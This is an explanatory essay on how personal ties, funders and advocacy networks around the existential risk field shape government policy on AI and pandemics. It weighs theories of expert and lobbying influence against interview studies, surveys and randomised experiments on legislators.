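# How Personal Networks and Relationships Shape Existential Risk Policy

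## What is existential risk policy, and whose relationships bear on it?

Existential risk policy is what governments do, or could do, about dangers that might end the human species or permanently ruin its prospects. The usual examples are engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers at a handful of universities began to treat such dangers as a single subject in the early 2000s. They and their allies have since tried to influence governments, partly through people they know, such as former colleagues in office, trusted advisers and friends of friends. People still disagree about how much these relationships achieve.

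Most of these researchers define an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss could occur even if people survived, for example under an inescapable worldwide tyranny. A global catastrophic risk is a broader category that covers death or damage on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity survives. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a global catastrophe but almost certainly not an existential one.

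Congress defined the terms a little differently in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. The act limits "existential risk" to extinction, which excludes permanent tyranny. Such a tyranny may still count as a global catastrophic risk, which the act describes as anything that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Philosophers have not settled on a definition either. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) surveys the candidates and finds fundamental questions still open, including whether the loss is one of potential or of expected value.

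### The policies at stake

Existential risk policy includes binding rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm) and the federal government the power to block unsafe models. Proposals in other bills before Congress range from mandatory incident reports to a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability.

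Another is a government institute that tests AI models and advises ministers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A new administration can close or redirect an office without a statutory basis, which is one reason advocates want such bodies written into law. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that a bipartisan House proposal would do that for existing federal AI programmes.

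In biology, the standard proposal is to require companies that sell custom DNA to check each order for the sequences of dangerous pathogens. Some proposals are only for governments to review the whole range of threats regularly. The 2022 act requires a national assessment of global catastrophic risk. In Britain, where the government keeps a register of the gravest emergencies, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a new "three lines of defence" system for managing risk. His paper is one of several on policy in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers*.

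### The people, and how they meet

The literature on this subject often treats the researchers, advocates and funders who work on reducing existential risk as one field. The staff of AI companies, who are outside that field, know the technology best and have a financial stake in the rules. The people involved in government are the civil servants who draft and carry out policies, the legislators who vote on them, and the legislators' aides.

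Aides matter more than outsiders tend to think. Members commonly rely on them for expertise, and some aides write bills or amendments, according to *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026), a post by someone who works on AI safety in the San Francisco Bay Area. Many aides want to learn more about AI and "don't know who to trust". That gives them good reason to rely on people they already know.

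These roles overlap. Before the 2022 act passed, Brad Carson, a former congressman and senior national security official, and Mike Rogers, another former lawmaker, wrote an article urging Congress and the president to make it law that year. By November 2026, Carson was speaking for Public First, a political network that the AI company Anthropic helps to fund (Gage, 2026, *The AI factions*). His tie is probably a legislator's, an advocate's and a company's at once.

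People in these roles meet through shared universities, employers and conferences. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind, spoke at a conference in Oxford in January 2011. Fellowships place technical people in government offices, and advisory posts serve a similar purpose at a higher level. Ord, for example, has advised the office of the United Nations Secretary-General.

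Private conversations leave little trace, so anyone who tries to measure influence from public records will miss them. At Takeoff, a Washington gathering in November 2026, people involved in writing a bill described draft clauses to ethanelasky. The event ran under the Chatham House rule, which allowed ethanelasky to report the clauses afterwards but not who had described them.

### A small circle with few funders

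The network of people in existential risk policy is unusually dense, largely for historical reasons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin, a technology entrepreneur he had already met. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* recounts that Bostrom heard through another Oxford philosopher that Martin planned to fund research, and then made a case to the university. According to institute lore, Bostrom also happened to sit beside Martin at a donors' dinner. One of the three researchers Bostrom hired, Anders Sandberg, lodged with him in the house of the moral philosopher Derek Parfit.

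The institute grew to about 40 staff before the university closed it in 2024, and people left it to start or join neighbouring organisations. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history that he does not claim is unbiased, Sandberg (2024) writes that the institute's administrator became the founding director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which started in 2012. Ord, another senior researcher at the institute, helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The movement went on to supply many of the field's people and much of its money.

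A parallel circle formed in the Bay Area around Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute is older than Bostrom's Oxford institute. The two circles were in touch early, and Yudkowsky spoke at the Oxford institute's 2008 conference on catastrophic risk. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety came together in one community, held together by channels that include web forums and career advice.

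Academic disdain helped make the field insular. Until recently most academics thought the study of AI's existential risks "very fringe", a computer scientist says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Those who took it seriously had mainly one another to work with, and they came to share offices, homes and partners. An independent researcher who was recruiting a team also told Transformer that taking on someone you know is much easier than vetting a stranger. These ties extend into government. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, went on to lead safety work at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is married to a senior AI adviser at the field's largest funder.

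That funder is Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that it gave about $409 million to AI safety in 2025, nearly seven times as much as the next funder listed. An earlier edition noted that the large donors, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, were all established funders of the field, and that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from new ones. Coefficient Giving also funds press that covers the field. It is the main funder of Transformer and supports *Asterisk*, the magazine that published Ough's history.

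These relationships are not secret, and the people involved have taken some care over them. Open Philanthropy, which probably needs a disclosure rule more than most foundations, has asked its grant investigators to disclose relationships with family, romantic partners, close friends and former employers when these might overlap with their grants.

### The 2023 statement on extinction

On May 30, 2023, much of the AI industry publicly adopted this circle's concern. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that "[m]itigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it by the day of release.

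The statement's influence came from its signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. Professors from Chinese universities had also signed, and the full list in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* includes Ted Lieu, a serving member of Congress.

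The organisers wanted to create "common knowledge", so that anyone with the same worry could see how many respected people shared it. An aide with no contacts in the field could now look up who took extinction seriously, which a trusted acquaintance might otherwise have told them. The statement did not replace the old network, though. Hassabis had spoken at the Oxford conference twelve years earlier, and another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had given the keynote at a later one. The statement also did not commit any signatory to a particular law.

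### From a meeting to a lasting policy

There are five steps between a first conversation and a policy that lasts, and an idea can stall at any of them, so a meeting with a minister doesn't necessarily mean influence over a government.

1. Access is a meeting or a hearing. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on the dangers of future technologies. Both Ough and Sandberg mention the occasion, and neither reports any decision that came of it.
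2. Attention means that the politician notices the idea and perhaps repeats it. Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, quoted Ord in a speech to the UN General Assembly in 2021. The quotation by itself bound nobody to anything.
3. Uptake means that politicians adopt the idea and put their own effort behind it. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the US House in the summer of 2026, including one that would require incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. None had reached the full House by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.
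4. Enactment is a change in policy. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set rules for frontier AI developers, and OpenAI has suggested both as models for federal law, as Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported. They may go no further than this step. A draft by two House members, one from each party, would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
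5. Persistence means that the change outlasts the people who made it. Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters introduced the bill that became the 2022 act, under a slightly different name, as the Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* describes. Portman left the Senate within weeks of its passage. The Department of Homeland Security still produced the first assessment, which Pielke, in *Global Existential Risks*, reviewed on its release. The act requires another every ten years, so the arrangement has passed this test once.

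These steps don't always happen in order. A politician can get an idea from a book without meeting its author, and a law can pass because of a disaster that no adviser foresaw. Evidence that one step happened is weak evidence that the next one did, yet claims about the power of networks often rely on evidence for the first two.

### Which came first, the tie or the agreement?

Suppose a senator meets an extinction-risk researcher every month and then sponsors a bill on AI. The researcher may have persuaded the senator, or the senator may have already wanted the bill and sought the researcher's help with it. Politicians choose their advisers, and they tend to choose people who already agree with them. This possibility of reverse causation makes it hard to judge the influence of relationships throughout this subject.

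ethanelasky reports that the congressional offices most interested in hearing from the safety community are those already pushing AI safety bills. Contact and support would therefore be strongly correlated even if no meeting had changed anyone's mind. Lieu signed the 2023 statement, so he would presumably welcome a meeting with its organisers, but that would tell us little about whether they could persuade a sceptic.

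Sometimes a personal tie and a shared view both have an earlier cause. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, the funder's executive director, was to join OpenAI's board. The grant page, *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), justified the partnership partly by saying that OpenAI's leaders were "highly value-aligned" with the funder. It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Christiano and Dario Amodei, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The published reasoning doesn't show whether friendship led to the grant or whether a shared worry about AI had brought these people into both the same house and the same line of work, and the people involved might find it hard to say.

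To judge a relationship's influence, we need to know what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe directly. Dates help, since a politician who held a view before meeting an adviser did not get it from that adviser. Researchers can also compare similar politicians with and without the relationship, or look at what happens when a relationship ends. An experiment that assigns contact at random would be best, but this is seldom possible with heads of government.

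Even when a politician's agreement came before the relationship, the relationship may strongly influence what goes into a bill. Some of the draft clauses that ethanelasky heard about would have excluded nonprofits from becoming licensed outside evaluators of AI models, or barred evaluators from hiring people who had recently left an AI company. Rules like these could exclude METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and has recruited from the companies that build them. Two legislators equally keen on AI safety could therefore end up with quite different evaluators depending on whom their aides happened to call.

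By late 2026 the field had many competitors for those calls. Gage counts six factions in American AI politics. The tech right, funded by venture capital and OpenAI money, wants a single federal law to override state laws, while the AI safety faction wants binding rules for the leading companies. AI populists object mainly to who controls the technology. Populists in Donald Trump's MAGA movement share some of that distrust, and The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes conservative fears for workers, children and local communities. The other two factions, AI ethics advocates and pragmatists who focus on the text of bills, stayed out of the year's election spending. The alliances can be strange. Justen notes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren ended up on the same side of an AI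 bill.

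## Why would a politician's trust in a person decide which risks get taken up?

An aide who hears on one of those calls that a new technology might end civilisation can't check the claim in the usual ways. Humanity has never gone extinct, so there are no past cases to consult, and the technical arguments take months to learn. But the aide can form some view of the caller, so trust in the messenger probably matters more here than it does for flood defences, where engineers can point to decades of river levels.

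Social scientists have at least four accounts of how relationships affect which issues governments take up. None was developed with extinction in mind, but all four are relevant to a danger that nobody can verify. They differ on whether the relationship changes what the politician believes.

### What a warning is worth

The source of a warning can matter as much as its content. In an invented example, a minister gives a newly reported risk a 5% chance of being serious. An adviser whom the minister has known for years warns about 80% of serious risks and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 such risks, 50 would be serious, and the adviser would warn about 40 of them and 95 of the other 950. So 40 of the adviser's 135 warnings would be right, and on hearing one the minister should raise the estimate from 5% to about 30%.

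Now a lobbyist gives the same warning. The lobbyist also catches 80% of serious risks but raises the alarm about 60% of the others, perhaps because a client sells the remedy. That makes 40 correct warnings and 570 false ones, so the minister's estimate should rise only to a little under 7%. The lobbyist and the adviser miss the same share of serious risks, so the difference between the two estimates comes entirely from the lobbyist's extra false alarms.

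This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The minister starts with odds of 1 to 19 and multiplies them by the ratio of the messenger's two rates. The ratio is 8 for the adviser and only 4/3 for the lobbyist.

In practice the minister has only an impression of these rates. If the minister wrongly credits the lobbyist with the adviser's low rate of false alarms, the estimate still jumps to 30%. Misplaced trust changes the estimate as much as deserved trust does, so we can't tell from a story about a trusted friend who changed a minister's mind whether the friend was right. The minister can also mistake an accurate outsider for a lobbyist, in which case the estimate will be only 7%.

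With everyday risks, experience would eventually correct the minister's impression of an adviser. People learn which weather forecasters to believe because they see the next day who was right. A warning about extinction offers no usable feedback, so the minister has to guess the false-alarm rate from other things, such as the adviser's record on ordinary matters, what the adviser stands to gain and who will vouch for them. A minister who has known the adviser for a long time already has most of this information.

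In the same example, if a second adviser with the same record independently reaches the same conclusion, the minister's estimate should rise from 30% to about 77%. It should stay at 30% if the second adviser is only repeating what the first one said. An outsider may find it hard to tell which has happened, because people in this field have shared offices, homes and a main funder.

A reasonable objection is that a lack of time, staff or anything specific to sign could matter more than what a minister believes about a risk. A 5% chance of a catastrophe is already high enough to justify some precautions, so a minister who does nothing at 5% may well do nothing at 30%.

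### Experts and uncertainty

Haas's *Introduction* (1992), which opens a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, comes closest to the arithmetic above. Haas argued that governments often don't know where their own interests lie on technical problems, and turn for help to an "epistemic community", a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain. Its members share values, a view of what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence and a policy project.

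The process often starts with a crisis or shock, because officials don't always notice how little they understand without one. The experts then give their interpretation of how the danger works and what different policies would do about it. If members of the network also gain power inside ministries or international secretariats, their view of the problem can outlast the crisis that brought them in.

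If this is right, governments facing an unfamiliar risk that nobody can verify will depend heavily on experts, and whoever frames the problem first will have considerable power. But Haas adds that when experts split into factions, governments tend to settle the matter on political grounds. Haas also reports that earlier studies found scientists had only a slight and passing influence on American policy. John Ikenberry, a contributor to the special issue, concluded from the economic settlement after the Second World War that expert agreement had been possible only in areas away from political conflict.

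These qualifications matter for AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, has long dismissed the worry. The field also has no agreed test for its claims. In *Existential Advocacy*, a 2024 study of lawyers who work on existential risk, Bliss notes how far the field's estimates diverge. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. William MacAskill, another founder of effective altruism, has suggested it is probably below 1%. The field has the shared values and policy project that Haas describes, but it is less clear that it has the shared standards of evidence.

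Most later research on the theory looked narrowly at groups of scientists and took one case at a time, according to Cross (2013) in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*. This limits the evidence for the theory, because a single case can show that experts mattered on some occasion but not how often governments hear out an equally united group of experts and then ignore them.

### Acquaintances and brokers

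Haas assumes that the government can find its experts. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973) may help explain how it might hear of them. Granovetter started from the fact that close friends tend to know each other. If Anna is close to both Ben and Clara, then Ben and Clara will probably meet, and soon all three will know the same things. News from a different circle therefore has to come through someone Anna knows only slightly.

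Granovetter tested the idea on people in a Boston suburb who had recently found a new job through a contact. Only about 17% had been seeing that contact at least twice a week, while 28% had been doing so once a year or less. Later sociologists, especially Ronald Burt, focused on the broker, a person who links two groups that otherwise have little contact. A broker hears things early and has some control over what passes between the two groups.

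On this account, a politician would usually hear about a strange new risk from an acquaintance rather than a close friend. An advocate with a hundred friends inside the field would be less useful than one who used to sit in Congress. Brad Carson, the former congressman who came to speak for an AI policy network, is a fairly good example of a broker.

But hearing about a risk is different from believing in it. Granovetter argued that people's trust in a leader depends heavily on whether they know somebody who can vouch for that leader. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007), Damon Centola and Michael Macy argued that news can spread through a single contact, but people usually want to see several others do something costly or controversial before they try it themselves. Warning the public about human extinction is that kind of act for a minister. So a single acquaintance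 can probably get a minister to pay attention to a new risk, but the minister may need support from several people they already take seriously before acting on it.

### Waiting for the window

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is mostly about timing. It draws on 247 interviews with people in and around American health and transport policy. Kingdon described three streams that run more or less separately. In one, people notice problems. In another, specialists work on proposals, often for years before anyone wants them. The third is politics, including elections, staff changes and shifts in public mood. The three meet during a policy window, a short period when a problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide. Some windows are predictable, such as when an expiring law is up for renewal, and others open after a disaster.

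Kingdon's account still gives a role to people he calls "policy entrepreneurs", who invest their time and reputation in a proposal and push it through when the window opens. They need a reason to be heard, such as expertise, an official position or the people they speak for. They also need connections or negotiating skill, though Kingdon thought persistence was probably more important than either.

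Disasters help create opportunities to pass laws, but human extinction would leave no one to pass them. Advocates of reducing extinction risk therefore have to rely on smaller disasters, frightening advances in technology or a change of government. Until one of these happens, even an excellent relationship with a politician may produce nothing. Afterwards, the same relationship may produce a law within a month, and someone who observed only that month would probably give the relationship too much credit.

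### Helping people who already agree

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) tries to explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already support them, a pattern found in studies going back to the 1960s. This looks like wasted effort if lobbying is persuasion. Lobbying doesn't look much like bribery either, because the sums are too small. One careful analysis found that American farm groups had raised their contributions by only $180 for each vote they gained on the 1985 farm bill.

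Hall and Deardorff proposed that lobbying is mainly a subsidy. A legislator cares about many issues and has too little time and staff for most of them. The lobbyist provides research, draft text and information about how others will vote. This help lets the legislator achieve more of what they already want, rather than changing what they want.

The model also explains why lobbyists favour their strongest allies. Suppose an office has 100 staff hours a week and spends 5 on pandemics. A lobbyist saves the office 10 hours by writing a speech that the member was going to give anyway. The model assumes that the office divides the saved time in the same proportions as before, so pandemics gain only half an hour. An office that already spent 40 hours on pandemics would add 4, and one with no interest in the subject would add none.

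The lobbyist achieves more with the same effort when the legislator's office has to contribute too. Hall and Deardorff describe a lobbyist who suggests a good amendment, and the legislator then tells an aide to drop other work and develop it. They compare this to a matching grant, in which the recipient must put in money to receive any, and they think this is the more realistic picture.

In the subsidy model, legislators trust a lobbyist because the two already want the same thing, which the lobbyist's public record usually makes easy to check. This reverses the order in the example of the minister, where trust came first and belief followed. The model also explains why legislators make time for think tanks and charities that have no money or votes to offer, which would include most organisations that work on existential risk.

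But a new risk has very few allies, and the model predicts that lobbyists will seldom approach uncommitted politicians. Taken literally, this means that help will go to a handful of early enthusiasts while everyone else learns nothing about the risk. That is close to what ethanelasky saw in Washington, where the offices keenest to meet the AI safety community were those already pushing AI safety bills. The model doesn't explain where the first enthusiasts come from. Hall and Deardorff allow that lobbyists sometimes try to change minds, under conditions they consider important but relatively uncommon. The arrival of an entirely new danger may well be one of those conditions.

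### Where the predictions conflict

The four accounts make different predictions. They can be combined into a sequence in which an acquaintance mentions the risk, a shock makes it urgent, experts explain it and lobbyists help with the bill. Some policies may happen this way, but the combined account fits any outcome, so no evidence could show it to be wrong.

Suppose a senator says nothing about engineered pandemics for ten years and then sponsors a bill on DNA orders. Haas would expect that the senator had been unsure, consulted experts and formed a new view. Hall and Deardorff would expect that the senator had cared all along but lacked the staff. A diary or an old speech could in principle show which explanation is right. The two accounts also differ on what happens when the advisers leave, because a senator who learned from them will still have the knowledge, while one who relied on their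 labour will need to find someone else to do the work.

These theories also conflict on how close a contact should be. Granovetter's argument implies that a slight acquaintance from a different social circle is more useful. The subsidy model implies that a long working relationship is, because only a lobbyist who deals with an office repeatedly can tell how it will use the help. Kingdon would say that the choice of contact matters less than having a proposal ready at the right time.

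This question matters in practice to an advocate deciding how to use a free afternoon. They could spend it with a friendly senator's overworked aide, at a reception full of strangers, drafting a bill that nobody wants yet, or trying to get two quarrelling groups of scientists to agree. The theories imply different answers about which is the best use of the time.

### What policymakers told two interviewers

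The most direct test comes from Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*. From late 2019 through 2020, they interviewed 16 people whose work touched on the governance of AI or biotechnology, for 30 to 80 minutes each. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and others worked in civil society or the private sector. Nathan and Hyams grouped the answers into four themes, including "Influence".

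Under that theme they report a strong belief that individuals can make a difference by doing their jobs well. One international civil servant stressed the importance of "micro-conversations" with bright people who might go on to advise a government or a sovereign wealth fund. The civil servant said that if such a conversation slightly changed how someone saw the world, and that person later allocated tens of billions of dollars, it might be the most influential thing the civil servant had ever done, "but I'll never know".

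An advocate whose job was to influence legislators gave the most concrete example. A senior aide to a member of Congress had become convinced that certain catastrophic risks deserved more attention. The advocate helped the aide make a small wording change in a directive that would send a significant amount of money to research on the ethics of the subject. The advocate said the member "doesn't really actually care or understand these issues".

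If the story is accurate, policy changed without the politician taking up the risk. This fits none of the four theories neatly. The help with the wording looks like a subsidy, but Hall and Deardorff treat a legislator and staff as one enterprise with shared goals, and here the aide had a goal that the member didn't share. An argument had also changed the aide's mind, which is closer to Haas's theory. The person whose trust mattered was an unelected aide. But the advocate is the only source for this story. Nathan and Hyams don't report the aide's version, and nobody knows whether the money would have gone to similar research anyway.

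Other interviews give some support to the rival accounts. One interviewee who had moved from government research to civil society compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, which is roughly the premise of the subsidy model. In late 2019, months before the Covid pandemic, a senior epidemiologist predicted that the world would take pandemics seriously only after something terrible had happened, just as the United States took homeland security seriously only after September 11. The international civil servant also said that people can rarely make a difference once political positions have "crystallised". That agrees with Ikenberry, and it suggests that private influence over AI policy should have become harder as the parties and their donors took sides.

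Trust was scarce even among these insiders. One interviewee found that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and thought "tail end risk mitigation" was a safer phrase. Another hoped that in three to five years people could mention existential risk to a four-star general without sounding like a "doomsday prepper". Several also said that articles and speeches by eminent figures were influential, such as those of Henry Kissinger, who had written about AI in 2018. A reader can trust Kissinger's judgement without having met him, so some of the trust that matters here doesn't depend on a personal relationship.

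Nathan and Hyams think personal influence works best where governments have neglected a risk almost by accident, because no department was clearly responsible for it or nobody had the right words to describe it. They expect it to achieve much less where the obstacle is military or economic competition between states.

Nathan and Hyams started with trusted contacts and relevant organisations, then "snowballed" by asking each participant to suggest others. This got them some very senior people, but their sample leans towards people whom someone in or near the field could already reach. Officials who had never met anyone from the field, or had met them and lost interest, would mostly be missing. Such a sample can show how a relationship might work, but not how often relationships work or whether ideas reach policymakers just as well without them. Nathan and Hyams don't claim that their sample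 represents policymakers in general.

The participants were also judging their own importance. When asked about obstacles and opportunities, they named no new obstacles at the level of individuals and saw individual action as an opportunity. They may be right, but most people are reluctant to tell an interviewer that their work makes no difference. People are also more likely to remember a conversation that came before a success than the many that led nowhere.

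Better interviewing would not entirely solve this. Cairney, Williams and Head (2026), in *Interviewing policymaker elites*, explain that senior officials tend to give bland answers unless they know the interviewer personally or through a common network. Some will talk only if nobody records them, which leaves other scholars with no transcript to check. Researchers who use interviews to study the influence of connections therefore need connections of their own, and may end up studying the people who are easiest to reach.

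### What the advocates say

Bliss studied the subject from the advocates' side, through interviews with 53 people and a close study of the Legal Priorities Project, an organisation of legal researchers concerned with existential risk. Bliss describes an effort to choose goals and strategies through formal procedures that are supposed to reduce bias. In principle, then, these advocates decide what to work on by analysis and only later use contacts to pursue it. Bliss also describes a culture that values admitting uncertainty. Admitting uncertainty might make an adviser more credible to a minister who worries about false alarms, but it also gives a busy minister a reason to wait.

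One of Bliss's interviewees said that lawmakers often ask how they can think about extinction with so many "crocodiles closer to the boat". These lawmakers had granted access and seem to have been listening. They said that other things were more urgent, not that the warning was false. If they meant it, more trust would not have helped much, but extra help with their work might have. However, "I'm too busy" can also be a polite way to say "I don't believe you", and an advocate can't easily tell which a lawmaker means.

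Practical advice from inside the field strongly emphasizes relationships. In 2021, Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes collected the experience of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*. They advise researchers to keep a database of key people and their interests, and to concentrate on a few members of parliament at first. They recommend approaching political advisers for short-term aims and civil servants for long-term ones. They also advise researchers who meet a politician to explain how the proposal will avoid losing votes. Much of this fits Hall and Deardorff's account, since it amounts to finding people who might already be willing and making their work easier.

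Yet one of the guide's six case studies began without a personal introduction, when the centre's researchers answered an open House of Lords call for evidence on AI. Their networks helped later, with follow-up workshops and articles. Formal channels like this allow strangers to reach at least the stage of access.

The guide is weak evidence about what works. It rests on a survey of nine of the centre's experts, interviews with six, a focus group of 26, and short interviews with one policymaker and one go-between. It presents all six cases as successes, so readers can't tell whether failed attempts involved just as much networking. The centre also had a reason to see influence in its work, because Britain's periodic assessment of university research rewards impact outside academia. Rios Rojas and colleagues do acknowledge that governments sometimes never use the advice and that credit is hard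 to assign, and they ask researchers to consider what would have happened without their involvement. Probably the best question their interviewers asked was the one they put to the policymaker, "What made you trust this academic?", but the guide doesn't print the answer.

### Larger samples

Climate scientists are a useful comparison because they also bring governments an unwelcome long-term warning. Stoutenborough, Bromley-Trujillo and Vedlitz (2015), in *How to win friends and influence people*, analysed a 2005 survey that avoided the snowball problem. The researchers listed all 929 US authors who had published articles on climate change in 13 leading journals over ten years, and 514 of them took part.

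The survey asked for ratings from 0 to 10 of how strong the working relationship between climate scientists and policymakers was, and of how much scientists had done to turn climate change into a policy issue. Ratings of the relationship clustered towards the bottom of the scale and ratings of influence towards the top. So as a group, these scientists thought they had done a great deal to put climate change on the agenda without being on especially good terms with the people who set it.

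Results for individual scientists are more mixed. Scientists who had more contact from state or local officials gave higher ratings for both relationship and influence. Contact from federal officials had no clear link to relationship ratings and was only inconsistently linked to influence ratings. Scientists who trusted federal officials reported a better relationship but no more influence. The pattern was nearly the reverse for trust in state officials, which Stoutenborough and colleagues find perplexing.

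Another result fits the suspicion that politicians listen to what suits them. Scientists who believed that the United States could adapt to a warmer climate reported better relationships with policymakers than those who didn't. Stoutenborough and colleagues suggest that officials prefer such scientists because adaptation lets them put off hard decisions. Haas had raised the same possibility, describing leaders who defer only to advice that serves goals they already have. This is discouraging for people who want governments to act early against a danger that may never materialise.

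All of these are scientists' perceptions, including their trust in officials. The survey didn't measure whether officials trusted the scientists, which the example of the minister depends on. People may also feel influential because officials consult them, whatever happens to their advice. And the question about influence concerned the agenda, so even accurate answers would be evidence of influence over what gets attention, not over laws.

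Research on how policymakers use evidence in general also suggests that relationships matter. In 2014 Kathryn Oliver and colleagues published a systematic review, which searches the literature by fixed rules, of 145 studies on what helps and hinders policymakers in using research. Most of the studies were about health. The most frequently reported barriers were poor access to good, relevant research and research that arrived too late. Collaboration and better relationships between researchers and policymakers were among the most frequently reported aids. However, the review counted how often studies mentioned each factor, which doesn't show how much effect it had.

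Oliver returned to the subject in 2022 with different co-authors, after universities and funders had invested a lot of money in building such relationships. Cairney and colleagues cite that work for the judgement that the investment had only a modest effect on how academics engage with government and on the results. Their own explanation is that most academics who approach governments know too little about how policy is made, including whom they should get to know. Experiments that randomly vary who contacts a legislator can avoid many of the problems with interviews and surveys.

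## Does a personal connection measurably change what legislators do?

Researchers have randomised small things, such as a few words in an email, the place of a meeting or who gives a briefing, because they can't randomly assign legislators a trusted friend who worries about human extinction and compare their bills with other legislators' ten years later. Others have studied cases where lobbyists lost a connection for reasons outside their control.

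The bills in these experiments dealt with ordinary matters like veterans' benefits and college grants. Most of the studies measure only the earlier of the five steps of influence, by counting meetings, public statements of support and cosponsorships. Cosponsoring, which means formally signing on to another legislator's bill, is a fairly undemanding form of uptake.

### Who gets a meeting

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether donors get better access. They used a summer 2013 campaign by CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted members of the US House to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. CREDO emailed the offices of 191 House members, all from one party, who had not yet backed the bill. It asked each office to meet about a dozen local CREDO members, all of whom had given money to political campaigns.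 The emails to 64 randomly chosen offices called the attendees "local campaign donors", while the other 127 emails called them "local constituents".

The donors met the member of Congress or the chief of staff in 8 of 64 offices (12.5%), compared with 3 of 127 (2.4%) for the constituents. A gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain because there were only eleven such meetings.

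The label made much less difference to whether a meeting happened at all. About 48% of offices agreed to a meeting with the donors and 43% to one with the constituents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (One sentence in the manuscript mistakenly reports the shares that refused as the shares that agreed, as its table shows.) If we count only meetings with a legislative assistant, a local district director or someone more senior, the figures are 38% and 31%, a gap that could also be due to chance. Since aides often write bills, an advocate who mainly needs to meet the right aide may do nearly as well without donors.

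This is a weak connection, because the email didn't name the donors or say they had ever given to this particular legislator. Kalla and Broockman think a donor who hands over a cheque in person would probably do at least as well. Their experiment can't show why the label worked. The offices may have hoped for money, or assumed that donors know more and care more about policy.

The better access produced no visible change in support. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, the same share in each group, and several of their offices had never answered the email. The House never voted on the bill, and nine cosponsors are too few to show whether access affects support.

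Other signals can also improve access to legislators. *Getting a High Heel in the Door*, an experiment on lobbying by women's groups in state legislatures, found that male legislators were twice as likely to respond to a meeting request if it signalled that constituents had mobilised. Donors don't seem to have an advantage everywhere. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent freedom of information requests to municipalities in five states and found no evidence that donors had better access. Officials have a legal duty to answer such requests, so they have less room for favours than legislators deciding whom to meet.

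### The same briefing from an insider and an outsider

In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) tested whether a meeting changes the positions of members of a state legislature's lower house. A staffer from the bipartisan Veterans' Caucus offered 76 legislators a private briefing, and all of them accepted. Each briefing covered four veterans' bills that Zelizer had drawn at random from a list of 16, so every legislator heard about some bills and not others.

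Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of the others. In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer describes the effect as one new cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed and calls it relatively modest. But each legislator spent only about 15 minutes on four bills.

One of the 16 bills contained a drafting error bad enough to turn powerful lobbyists against it. The sponsor corrected it only after the briefings. Of the legislators who hadn't heard the briefing on this bill, 93% voted for it. Support was about 17 percentage points lower among those who had. Zelizer warns against reading much into a single bill picked out afterwards. But the result suggests that these legislators were using the information to judge the bill and not just doing the caucus a favour. Advocates for a new policy should perhaps expect a good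 briefing to sometimes lose them votes.

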